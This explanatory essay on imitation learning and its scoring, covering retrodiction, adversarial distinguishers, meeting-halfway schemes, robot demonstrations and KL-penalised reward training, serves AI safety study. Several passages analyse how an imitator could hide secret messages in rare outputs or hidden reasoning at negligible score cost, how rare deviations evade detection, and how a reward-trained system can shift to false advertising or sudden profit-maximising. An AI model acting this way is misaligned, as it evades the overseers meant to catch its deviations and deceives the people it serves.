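| 90 : 10 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.96 |
| 97.6 : 2.4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.89 |

All three guides give the right average weight, but only the last gives the right score, because its split is the true one. Of the 0.41 probability of Ruth's answer, 0.40 comes through the rent, which is 97.6 per cent. Any other guide's score falls short by the KL divergence KL(g‖true), where g is the guide's split. This is 0.07 for the 90:10 guide and 1.18 for the 50:50 guide. A *variational autoencoder*, one of Arbital's practical examples of retrodiction, trains an imitator and a guide together to raise the bound.

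No guide can raise the bound above the true score, so a high bound proves that the imitator is good, though a poor guide can make a good imitator look bad. Individual samples can overstate the probability, but seldom by much. Because the weights are never negative and average to q(y|x), an estimate can exceed ten times the true probability at most one time in ten.

### The human with two secret primes

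This method depends on finding a good guide, and for some tasks there is none. Suppose someone asks Ruth for a number that is hard to factor. She has her computer pick two random 300-digit primes, keeps them secret, and replies with their product. An imitator that does the same is perfect. To score it, however, the guide has to work out Ruth's primes from their product, because every other pair gives her answer a probability of zero. That means factoring a number of about 600 digits, and widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to do this. Guessing wouldn't work either, because there are roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so even a perfect imitator would get an estimate of zero every time.

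Taylor and colleagues call an algorithm "reversible" if it can also run efficiently from the answer back to the steps. They write that variational autoencoders can efficiently imitate only humans who use such algorithms, which they consider a fairly strict limitation. Adversarial training does not have this limitation. According to Arbital, even if a human's behaviour is easy to imitate, there may be no efficient model that provably gives that behaviour a high probability.

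Leaving out the hidden reasoning doesn't help. *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, a post about systems that write one piece of text after another, considers a model that has to print the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. If a fast model did this with the right probabilities, anyone could factor a product quickly by typing it in and letting the model continue. The post also shows that no fast model can come close to the right distribution, assuming that factoring is hard for nearly all such products.

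More ordinary tasks have the same structure. A crime writer picks the culprit and then invents clues from which the culprit is meant to be hard to work out. In Twenty Questions, a player picks an object at the start, but a model without hidden notes has to answer each question by estimating which objects still fit all its earlier answers.

The post suggests letting the model write hidden notes, or having it print the primes before the product. Hidden notes let the model produce Ruth's kind of answer, but they are exactly the hidden steps that make the answer hard to score. Putting the primes first solves both problems, provided the training data contain the primes. If Ruth publishes them with her answer, the score is just

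log q(first prime) + log q(second prime | first) + log 1,

where the last term is zero because the product follows from the primes. She doesn't even have to publish both. With one prime, the guide can find the other by division. For the crime novel, the culprit's name might go a long way.

Taylor and colleagues left open whether adding suitable information can make every such task reversible. People often can't say how they arrived at an idea, and recording every step might change how Ruth thinks. Scoring the steps also commits the imitator to her method, although another method might give the same answers with less computation. Some tasks also require the steps to stay secret. If Ruth's product is an encryption key, the trainers may see the primes, but the finished imitator must not print them.

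### Rewarding language models for likely answers

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to reason with rewards based on the probability of a reference answer. Few of them use a separate guide, because a guide for a large model would also be large and take a lot of compute to train. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own reasoning instead. The model reasons without seeing the reference answer, and its reward is log q(y*|x, z). This corresponds to the 50:50 guide in the table, because the imitator chose each line half the time. The bound is loose, but the method doesn't require a second system.

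They tighten the bound by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the probabilities of the answer under each before taking the logarithm. In the lease example, this raises the bound from −2.07 with one line to −1.48 with two and −1.10 with four. They mostly used four lines. Each update makes helpful reasoning more frequent and also applies ordinary supervised learning, which makes the reference answer more probable after whatever reasoning the model wrote.

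In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the program computes this reward by replacing the model's answer with the reference answer and taking the log-probability of the replacement. The model doesn't have to produce the reference answer by chance, so even a failed attempt gets an informative score.

With short mathematics answers, Tang and colleagues' method did about as well on new problems as training with a program that checks answers. It did slightly better than that training on a set of about 22,000 problems, at least 40 per cent of which the program couldn't check, when another language model helped to mark the answers.

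Training with the checking program raised accuracy on these problems without raising the probability of the reference answers. The program rewards all of the many expressions that can be equivalent to the reference, so the model can become more accurate without becoming more likely to write what the human wrote.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply the same idea to ordinary text. The model writes a short thought before the next token, and the reward is

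r = log q(real next token | text, thought) − log q̄(real next token | text),

where q̄ is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, which predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the real token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, it earns −0.69. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in KL(p‖q) that the thought achieves, so it directly measures how much thinking improves the imitation.

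A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.0 on mathematics and science tests, up from 30.3. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same text raised the average only to 30.9. After identical further training, the first model averaged 42.5 and the second 39.9. These tests measure how well a model solves problems, so they are at best indirect evidence that it writes more like a human.

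*Reinforcement Pre-Training* rewards only exact matches. The trained model correctly predicted 23.8 per cent of the hardest tokens in a collection of mathematics texts, compared with 20.4 per cent for the original model without reasoning. The original model predicted only 1.4 per cent correctly when it reasoned first, so it had to learn how to reason about the next word. But an exact-match reward favours always naming the most likely continuation, as in the example of Ruth's advice about the dog.

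### Why the logarithm matters

Rewarding the plain probability of the reference answer has the same flaw. For given reasoning, q(y*|x, z) is the chance that the model would produce y* if it answered now, so on average it equals the exact-match reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on two small models. For Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on a set of competition mathematics problems, they found:

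| Training | Correct when the model picks its likeliest words (%) | Correct when it draws words at random (%) | Average log-probability per token of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | −4.21 |
| Reward for an exact match | 42.7 | 41.4 | −2.63 |
| Reward: probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | −1.97 |
| Reward: log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | −0.79 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | −0.97 |

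The three rewards lead to similar accuracy when the model picks its most likely words, but only the log-probability reward improves on supervised learning in the last column. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the plain probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or zero. The log-probability reward differs enormously between the two, so the model keeps some probability for every plausible answer and is seldom confidently wrong.

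The middle column shows a drawback for imitation. A model that is uncertain which answer is right spreads its probabilities across several, so it sometimes makes mistakes when it draws an answer at random from them. Suppose Ruth always gets a certain sum right, but her imitator gives her answer a probability of only 60 per cent. The imitator then gets the sum wrong 40 per cent of the time, even though its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty.

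The rewards differ more when answers are long. The probability of reproducing a whole proof is practically zero whatever the reasoning, so the plain-probability reward taught the models almost nothing about proofs. The log-probability reward worked as well as supervised learning, but only because the models stopped reasoning. On a collection of proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. At the start of training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so the reward favoured short reasoning. Penalties for short reasoning kept it long, but the results got worse.

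Tang and colleagues beat supervised learning on proofs, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as much training, with larger batches. Whether reasoning helps a model imitate long human texts may therefore depend on how much computing power its developers can use. Tang and colleagues also found that the supervised part of the update was essential for proofs, but that with short answers, a strong supervised part encouraged the model to memorise the answer regardless of its reasoning.

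Researchers who want correct answers object to the log score for a different reason. One improbable word can drag down the score of a whole sentence, as when the reference answer uses "landlord" and the model gives "lessor" a higher probability. *RLPR* (2025) therefore averages the probabilities of the individual tokens. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the product is 0.008 but the average is 0.60.

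According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, the averaged reward agrees well with human judgements. Given one good and one bad answer, it ranks the good one higher about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a fixed rule and 69 per cent for a model that checks answers. Probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

This sensitivity to wording is appropriate for an imitator. If Ruth always says "landlord", a system that says "lessor" isn't imitating her. If she uses both words, the system gets the best expected log score by giving each word the probability that she uses it. Averaging plain probabilities instead loses this property, because for a one-word answer the best policy is again to put all the probability on the word she uses most.

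If the aim is to make human answers probable, it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should help at all. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it adds nothing. One of their results concerns a variant of SPIN, the method that compares an expert's answers with the model's own. The model's own answers contribute, on average,

Σ q ∇ log q = ∇ Σ q = ∇ 1 = 0,

because probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is exactly the supervised update.

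In practice, they found that reinforcement learning produced better summaries even when it started from the same model and used the same human preferences. Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the summarization model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one equal to it in size.

### Rare deviations are almost free

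An imitator that behaves exactly like Ruth, except in a fraction e of its answers, has a KL divergence of −log(1 − e) from her. Its score is therefore only about e lower per answer, or about a millionth lower if it misbehaves once in a million answers.

This weakens the claim that retrodiction has no problem with hidden messages. A system that hides a message in every picture scores minus infinity on many of the human's pictures. But if it hides a message in only one picture out of a hundred and otherwise uses all the patterns, it loses only 0.01 per picture. For comparison, a perfect imitator scores −693 on the shading alone, because each of the 1,000 random bits lowers the score by log 2. A recipient with the key can try to decode every picture. The log score gives the system no reason to send messages, but a system with some other reason could send them and lose very little score.

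Such a loss would be too small to notice in the average score. On the question about the dog, even a perfect imitator's score has a standard deviation of about 0.62 across answers. Someone who already knew the perfect imitator's average score would need about 1.5 million of Ruth's answers to detect a loss of 0.001 at twice the standard error.

In long texts, much larger losses look negligible when scores are averaged per token. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that Llama's average log-probability per token on proofs was −1.1124 with the log-probability reward and −1.1127 with supervised learning, which they reasonably treat as a tie. But over a proof of 500 tokens, a difference of 0.0003 adds up to 0.15. An otherwise perfect imitator would lose that much if it misbehaved in 14 per cent of its answers. Nothing suggests that either model did this, but comparing their scores could not have ruled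 it out.

Training discourages rare deviations, but more weakly the rarer they are. In a standard language model, the gradient on the relevant parameter is proportional to e, the probability of deviating.

Honest forecasting can even require the imitator to give some probability to bad answers that the human would never give. Suppose the imitator has seen too little of Ruth to be certain of her character, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she recommends false advertising one time in ten. Its best forecast then gives false advertising a probability of 0.001. A separate program draws answers from the forecast, so the imitator will recommend false advertising about once in a thousand answers, even if Ruth never would. More data about Ruth would lower that figure only if they covered situations in which false advertising was tempting.

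Adversarial training has roughly the opposite weakness. It can penalise a single bad answer heavily, but only if the distinguisher detects it. Retrodiction penalises frequent deviations even if no one can recognise them. Neither method catches deviations that are both rare and hard to recognise.

The score depends on the system's hidden reasoning only through the probability the system then gives to the human's answer. A system could therefore also put a secret message in its reasoning without lowering its score, as long as the message left that probability unchanged. If anyone outside reads the reasoning, the protection described for pictures doesn't apply to it.

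### A score with no known maximum

Arbital's other objection is that retrodiction makes it hard to tell whether an imitator is bad in absolute terms. The expected score is

Σ p log q = −H(p) − KL(p‖q),

where H(p), the *entropy*, measures how unpredictable the human is, which nobody knows for a real person.

Arbital's example is Sudoku. If a puzzle has only one solution and the human never makes a mistake, a perfect imitator scores 0, and any lower score shows that something is wrong. Scores are harder to interpret when the human has a choice. Suppose a puzzle has a million solutions and Ruth picks one at random. A perfect imitator then scores log(1/1,000,000), or −13.8. An imitator that scores −15.0 could be filling in up to 70 per cent of its grids wrongly. But someone who believed the puzzle had three million solutions would expect a perfect imitator to score −14.9 and conclude that this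 one was nearly perfect.

An imitator can score close to a perfect one even when its imitation fails completely. For Ruth's products of two 300-digit primes, a perfect imitator would score about −1,368, if anyone could compute it. A system that writes random numbers of up to 600 digits scores about −1,382, only 1 per cent lower, yet fewer than one in a million of its numbers would be such a product.

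Scores on the same set of answers show which of two imitators is better. To find out whether either is good, the operators can sample some of its answers and inspect them, as a distinguisher would. With Sudoku, checking a few dozen grids is enough. The random numbers would be easy to detect, since half of them are even and a product of two large primes is odd. An imitator that multiplied three 200-digit primes instead of two 300-digit ones would be much harder to detect, because no known quick test can tell the two kinds of product apart.

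## When the learner cannot do what the human does

Adversarial training and retrodiction both give their best score to an imitator that reproduces the human's probabilities exactly. If an imitator can't do this, training favours the highest-scoring behaviour it is capable of, which may be useless. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that much of the theoretical analysis assumes the learner can reproduce the expert's policy, and calls this assumption impractical. The assumption is often plainly false in robotics. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a wheeled robot that learns to navigate from a person or a legged robot.

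### The robot that drops the blocks

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a human training a robot to stack blocks. Suppose that in 95 per cent of trials the human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the human's failures almost exactly.

Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want the robot to stack them slowly. The usual measures of similarity do not favour this (p is Ruth's distribution and q the robot's):

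| | Always drops them | Stacks slowly 95%, drops 5% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as Ruth | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| KL(q‖p) | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(p‖q) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If human and robot trials are equally common, the best distinguisher is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2.

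Christiano claimed that always failing maximises the chance of doing the same as the human, minimises the KL divergence and makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human. The first claim is correct. The second holds for KL(q‖p), which is log 20 for the robot that always fails and infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly, since Ruth never does. Whether the third holds depends on how one scores the distinguisher. Under the log score, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, always failing is best. If only accuracy counts, always failing is no better than failing 5 times in a hundred, because the distinguisher is right 97.5 per cent of the time in both cases.

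KL(p‖q) can't rank the robots, because all of them give Ruth's fast stack a probability of zero. A real model would give it some tiny probability δ. Its expected log score would then be 0.95 log δ + 0.05 log q(drop), which is highest when all the remaining probability goes to dropping the blocks. Slow stacking never occurs in the demonstrations, so giving it any of that probability lowers the score.

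The robot that always drops the blocks satisfies the copycat guarantee because it never does anything Ruth wouldn't do, although it drops them twenty times as often as she does. By the same standard, a robot surgeon could kill every patient if the surgeon it copied lost one in twenty. The useful robot breaks the guarantee because it does something Ruth wouldn't do. Christiano concluded that we don't have such a guarantee and don't want one.

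Michael Cohen, who proposed using copies of humans to guard against dangerous AI, was less worried because he expected a good enough predictor to learn whatever it could of what the human does. He may be right, but that doesn't help here, because the human doesn't stack slowly.

Language models can have this problem too. Suppose Ruth multiplies large numbers in her head, and writes down the right answer 95 per cent of the time and "not sure" the rest of the time. By most of these measures, a language model that can multiply only by writing out every step would imitate her best if it always wrote "not sure".

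### Counting only the features that matter

By the measures in the table, a slow stack is no closer to a fast one than a collapsed stack is. One remedy is a measure that ignores speed.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* uses a framework that makes the choice explicit. The expert's true reward is unknown, so the learner looks for a policy that performs well under every reward function in some class. If the class contains every function with values from 0 to 1, the robot's worst possible shortfall against Ruth is the total variation, which is 0.95 whether it always drops the blocks or stacks them slowly 95 per cent of the time and drops them the other 5 per cent. If the class contains only functions that value fast and slow stacks equally, the robot that usually stacks slowly has no shortfall, while the one that always drops the blocks still has a worst possible shortfall of 0.95.

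*Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, a short wiki entry by jessicat (2016), suggests matching only certain averages, or *moments*, of the human's behaviour. If the human answers with a number, the system could learn the mean and variance of her answers and draw its own from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. This is efficient, but the imitation can be poor in every other respect. Suppose Ruth estimates delivery times and says "2 days" and "10 days" equally often. The matching curve has a mean of 6 days and a standard deviation of 4, so about 38 per cent of the imitator's answers would fall between 4 and 8 days, which Ruth never says, and about 7 per cent would be less than zero.

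For sequences of actions, jessicat proposes a variant of inverse reinforcement learning. The system looks for a reward function under which a somewhat erratic reward-maximiser would probably have done what the human did. It then runs such a maximiser to imitate her. The imitation matches how often she moves between situations with particular features, but not necessarily her individual moves.

One can also add a score for selected features to a score for overall resemblance. The sum of two proper scoring rules is proper, since honest probabilities maximise both parts. A learner that can match the human exactly will do so whatever the weights, but if it can't, the weights determine how its behaviour differs from the human's. Suppose the robot minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus w times the squared difference between its success rate and Ruth's. At w = 0 it always drops the blocks.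 Its best policy is to drop them about 13 per cent of the time at w = 1, and about 6 per cent at w = 10.

Experiments with video demonstrations support a measure that ignores timing. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, show that matching individual frames fails to make a learner do things in the right order. Their reward instead measures the probability that the learner has covered the demonstration's frames in order, at any speed, so a slow stack would score well. When the timing of the demonstrations didn't suit the learner, this reward led to an average normalised return of 0.50 on one set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method.

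*The Imitator Game* (2026), a robotics benchmark, distinguishes four levels of imitation. A machine can copy a movement, reach the same end state, carry out the same task with different objects, or find a substitute that serves the same purpose. At the last level, a robot that has watched someone hammer in a nail uses a stone if there is no hammer. The robot is more useful at each successive level, but it can learn less from the demonstration about which methods are acceptable. A robot that chooses its own means to a human's purpose is close to an outcome-directed agent.

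This is also jessicat's worry about selective measures. The system may be acting dangerously wherever it departs from the human's way of doing the task. If the measure counts only where the blocks end up, for example, the robot is not penalized for knocking over a lamp on the way. jessicat could only hope that a crude model of the human would not be crude in a harmful way.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own proposal in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* changes the demonstrations instead of the measure, so that the human does the task in a way the machine can copy. The machine and the distinguisher play the same game as in adversarial training, but the human joins as a third player who always completes the task and, within that limit, tries to pass for the machine. The distinguisher must be able to learn to tell success from failure.

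In each round, the human and the machine both attempt the task, the distinguisher guesses, and all three adjust. With the blocks, the game might go like this:

1. Ruth stacks the blocks in 3 seconds and the robot drops them. The distinguisher learns that a fast stack means Ruth.
2. Ruth finds out that her speed gives her away and slows down to 10 seconds.
3. The distinguisher now associates slow stacks with Ruth. If she still drops the blocks 5 per cent of the time and the robot always does, the best distinguisher gives a slow stack a score of 1 and a collapse a score of 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. Before Ruth slowed down, a slow stack would have scored 0.
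4. The robot earns more by stacking slowly and learns to do so, until the distinguisher can no longer tell it from Ruth.

The robot is never rewarded for the stacked pile itself. Christiano emphasised that only the human's decisions aim at a result in the world, which he thought made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. The distinguisher may provide further protection. Ruth is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a distinguisher intelligent enough to recognise a catastrophic action could treat it as evidence that the machine chose it, and the operators could block any action the distinguisher attributes to the machine.

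### What the scheme cannot teach

Christiano describes what the machine can learn in this way as the *intersection* of its abilities and the human's. A task is in the intersection if both can accomplish it in ways that the distinguisher can't tell apart. The intersection may include much less than either can do alone. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, both can move, but moving isn't in the intersection because the distinguisher can tell walking from crawling.

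To see why the scheme can't go beyond the intersection, suppose the game ends with the machine still failing. The distinguisher can then tell the two apart, because the human always succeeds and it can recognise success. Its rule divides all the ways of accomplishing the task into a set H, which it attributes to the human, and a set A, which it attributes to the machine. The machine has found no way in H, or it would have passed for the human, and likewise the human has found none in A. A task is therefore outside the intersection exactly when the distinguisher can learn a division where the machine can't learn any way in H and the human can't learn any in A.

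Suppose Ruth's hands start to shake if she takes longer than 5 seconds. The rule "under 5 seconds means Ruth" then permanently distinguishes her from the robot, so the robot never learns to stack, even though both can. A distinguisher that ignored speed would solve the problem. The intersection depends on what the distinguisher detects, so a less sensitive one makes more tasks teachable but also lets more hidden deviations through.

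In Christiano's video game, the learner can't collect the star that the distinguisher treats as the sign of a human. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the learner can maximise any weighted sum of the features as well as the human can. In Arbital's version, the human helps by inspecting the distinguisher's rule. If the rule is a weighted sum, she may be able to read the weights. Otherwise, she can play the game and see what makes the distinguisher guess "human". She then stops collecting stars but still plays for the highest score she can get. The distinguisher has to find some other difference that the learner can work on, such as her higher score.

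Imitation may be harder if the human and the learner take quite different routes through the game. Christiano suggests letting the human direct a machine-controlled player with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the choices are hers but the movements look like a machine's. Or a program could start from her route and adjust it slightly until it fooled the distinguisher.

### Is it worth the trouble?

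When the learner can't copy the human, meeting halfway produces a robot that stacks the blocks, rather than the one that plain imitation produces, which always drops them. Cohen suspected that meeting halfway combined the drawbacks of imitation and approval, or at best did no better than plain imitation. He is right if the learner can already copy the human, because she then has no reason to change anything. He is also right that the machine can't surpass her this way without further steps, such as giving her AI assistants.

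Christiano admitted that the procedure takes a lot of work, so he would let the machine act alone most of the time and review only a few of its decisions, chosen at random or because another system suspected an error. In a review, everything pauses before the machine's action takes effect. The human studies the situation and the distinguisher without seeing that action, then produces her own. The distinguisher receives both actions and guesses which is the human's. If each review took two hours and one decision in 10,000 were reviewed, a million decisions would take 200 hours of review. Christiano also expected powerful learners to need few rounds, because they could foresee where the game would end. However, they would then have to predict what a person would do after hours of studying the distinguisher, which may be harder than predicting what she would do unprompted.

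The human also has to understand how the distinguisher tells her apart from the learner. Christiano suggests detailed feedback that lets her learn by trial and error, a distinguisher that is transparent by design, or one trained to produce explanations of its decisions. Explanations may not be enough, since the written reasons from RARO's critic revealed no stable standards. Even a clear rule is hard to satisfy if it changes each time the distinguisher is retrained.

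### Teaching people to teach robots

Robotics researchers have since tested something similar, usually replacing the distinguisher with feedback based on what the robot can physically do. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), 15 people used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate two tasks, moving a peg past an obstacle into a vial and tracing a circle. They often moved faster than the robot could, or outside its workspace.

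To detect this, the researchers trained one model to work out which command would produce a demonstrated movement, and another to predict where the robot would end up after that command. The larger the gap between the prediction and the demonstration, the lower the movement's feasibility. After each attempt, a screen could show the path coloured by feasibility. The handle could also vibrate during an attempt when feasibility was low. The robot's success rates were:

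| Feedback to the demonstrator | Peg (%) | Circle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 |
| Screen | 78 | 60 |
| Vibration | 66 | 80 |
| Both | 90 | 88 |

Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. For the peg, vibration produced more feasible movements than the screen did, but they varied more from one attempt to the next, and the robot learned less from them. Tracing the circle took more effort and was more frustrating with vibration alone. Both kinds of feedback show only where a movement is infeasible, so the person has to work out how to change it.

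The researchers also made the robot ignore infeasible parts of the demonstrations. With all the data from people who had received both kinds of feedback, this raised success only from 88 to 90 per cent on the peg and left it at 88 on the circle. With only the first half of the data, it raised success from 32 to 76 per cent on the peg and from 36 to 64 per cent on the circle.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) similarly gives less weight to demonstrated moves that the robot can't reproduce, but does so in adversarial training. This spares the human any extra work. However, if a program discarded every trial that the block-stacking robot couldn't reproduce, only the collapses would remain. Filtering is safe only if the remaining demonstrations include successes, and someone may have to provide those deliberately.

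The labour may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because people can learn to demonstrate well. In simulations for *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), every demonstration completed the task, yet differences in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the robot's success by 70 percentage points on average. In a study of 20 people, the researchers then used augmented reality to guide novices as they learned to demonstrate. After the guidance ended, robots taught by the trained novices outperformed those taught by untrained ones by an average of 63 points at handling blocks and 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained group still led by 24 to 39 points on new tasks. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) also found that the skill carried over. Their guidance improved robot learning by 89 per cent on the skill that the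 novices had practised teaching and by 70 per cent on skills they hadn't.

### Fitting demonstrations to a language model

Language models have trouble learning from human demonstrations for much the same reason that the model discussed earlier couldn't multiply in one step. An expert's solution leaves out steps that a human reader can fill in but the model needs to write down. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that training on such solutions can lead to superficial imitation or memorisation, especially in small models.

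Longer demonstrations are not always better. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on solutions to the same mathematics problems, written either with brief reasoning or with long reasoning full of second thoughts. These are their average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Size of the learner (parameters) | Trained on brief reasoning | Trained on long reasoning |
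|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Training on demanding demonstrations mainly changed how often the models used stylistic words such as "wait" and "but". The small models may have learned the wording of careful reasoning without the ability to do it. Training on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

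When a question has several good answers, developers can also choose the one that best suits the learner. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, kept the answer to which the learner already gave the highest probability. On coding and mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way averaged 36.3, compared with 32.7 when it trained on answers from the strongest model available, which had 405 billion parameters. In this experiment, they first removed the new answers that were wrong. Without such a check, this method could select a wrong answer because the learner gives it a high probability.

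A very hard problem may have only one human solution, and no version of it that suits the model. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that training directly on human solutions to competition problems made a model perform worse than it had before training. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the solutions in its own way. The model proposes each token without access to the human solution, and a frozen copy of the model that has the solution replaces any token to which it assigns too low a probability. The rewritten solution reads like the model's own reasoning but reaches the same answer as the human's.

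A model that knows the destination can cheat on the way, for example by ignoring an inconvenient part of a result to reach the known answer. Mendes and colleagues counter this with another copy, which receives only the human's intermediate results and tends to jump from one to the next. Training minimises

KL(q‖full solution) − γ · KL(q‖results only),

where q is the learner's distribution over the next token and γ lies between 0 and 1. This pulls the learner towards the copy with the full solution and pushes it away from the one that takes shortcuts. With fewer than 1,000 human solutions, the method raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31 per cent.

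*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes the closest machine counterpart to meeting halfway. A teacher model receives a question with its solution and writes an explanation for a student model. The teacher's reward rises with the probability the student assigns to the solution after reading the explanation. It falls with the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution over the words of the explanation and the student's, when the student is given only the question. This penalty keeps the teacher from earning a high reward by repeating the solution. Each step has to be one the student might have written itself, much as Ruth has to stack the blocks in a way the robot could.

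Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5 on three tests of mathematics and science after training on explanations from a teacher of the same size, and 46.6 after training on edited reasoning from far larger models. But in Christiano's scheme a person chooses how to do the task, whereas this teacher was itself trained by reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for explanations that were useful and natural to the student, regardless of whether a human would have reasoned that way.

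## Maximising a reward while staying close to a human-imitator

Developers train many language models with a compromise similar to the one in the teacher model's reward. They start from an imitative model, the *base policy*, and train it to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a system that maximised a learned reward alone could exploit errors in that reward. Developers hope the penalty lets the system improve on the human without doing anything the human wouldn't do.

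### The penalty and its solution

Let q(y|x) be the base policy's probability for answer y, π(y|x) the probability that the system gives it after reward training, and R(x, y) the reward. Training maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖q), with y drawn from π,

where β is the weight of the penalty. This direction of the divergence penalises answers that the base policy would hardly ever give, and it is easy to estimate because both distributions belong to models. For each token the system writes, the program subtracts β times the difference between the two log-probabilities.

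The best policy under this objective is

π*(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, replace log q in the objective with log π* − R/β + log Z. The rewards cancel and leave β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π = π*. Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a belief update, in which the base policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

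The furniture company example shows how much depends on β. The base policy is the imitator that was uncertain about Ruth's character and gave false advertising a probability of 0.001. The reward is the chance of profit after each answer (0.27 for the lease, 0.20 for the sofas and 0.63 for the false advertising).

| | Base policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate the lease | 0.599 | 0.616 | 0.718 | 0.294 | 0.000 |
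| Stop making sofas | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.238 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| Advertise them as fireproof | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.657 | 1.000 |
| Average chance of profit | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| KL(π‖q) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 3.95 | 6.91 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes false advertising the usual answer instead of a rare one. If the base policy had been a perfect copy of Ruth, false advertising would never have occurred at any β.

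The divergence in the last row can't rise any further, because always giving the same answer y produces a divergence of −log q(y|x), which is 6.91 if the base policy gives that answer one time in a thousand. For a one-in-a-billion answer, the divergence is only 20.7. A fairly small divergence is therefore enough for the system to always do something that the base policy would practically never do.

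### An imitator that can't rule things out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this makes the penalty unreliable for advanced systems, because a system that maximises reward can look for inhuman behaviour that a careful imitator can't rule out.

Training on Ruth's answers makes KL(p‖q) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖q) small, but neither limits KL(π‖p), the divergence of the final system from Ruth. If reward training changes nothing in the example, KL(π‖q) is 0 and KL(p‖q) is 0.001, but KL(π‖p) is infinite because the system sometimes recommends false advertising and Ruth never does.

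The main theorem assumes an ideal imitator. It considers every way of behaving that a computer program could produce, gives a program of n bits a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates these probabilities on the human's record by Bayes' rule. The theorem concerns a situation in which something happens for the first time, such as an order from Greenland. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about Ruth and change it to "Ruth behaves like this until an order comes from Greenland, and then does whatever maximises profit".
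2. The changed hypothesis needs a program at most Δ bits longer, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. No order has ever come from Greenland, so both hypotheses predicted Ruth's record equally well and the data can't separate them.
4. The same is true of every hypothesis about Ruth. When the order arrives, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to her becoming a profit-maximiser.
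5. A system that becomes one at that moment has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, or about 0.69Δ in natural logarithms, for the rest of its life. (The published theorem states a looser limit, Δ/log 2.)

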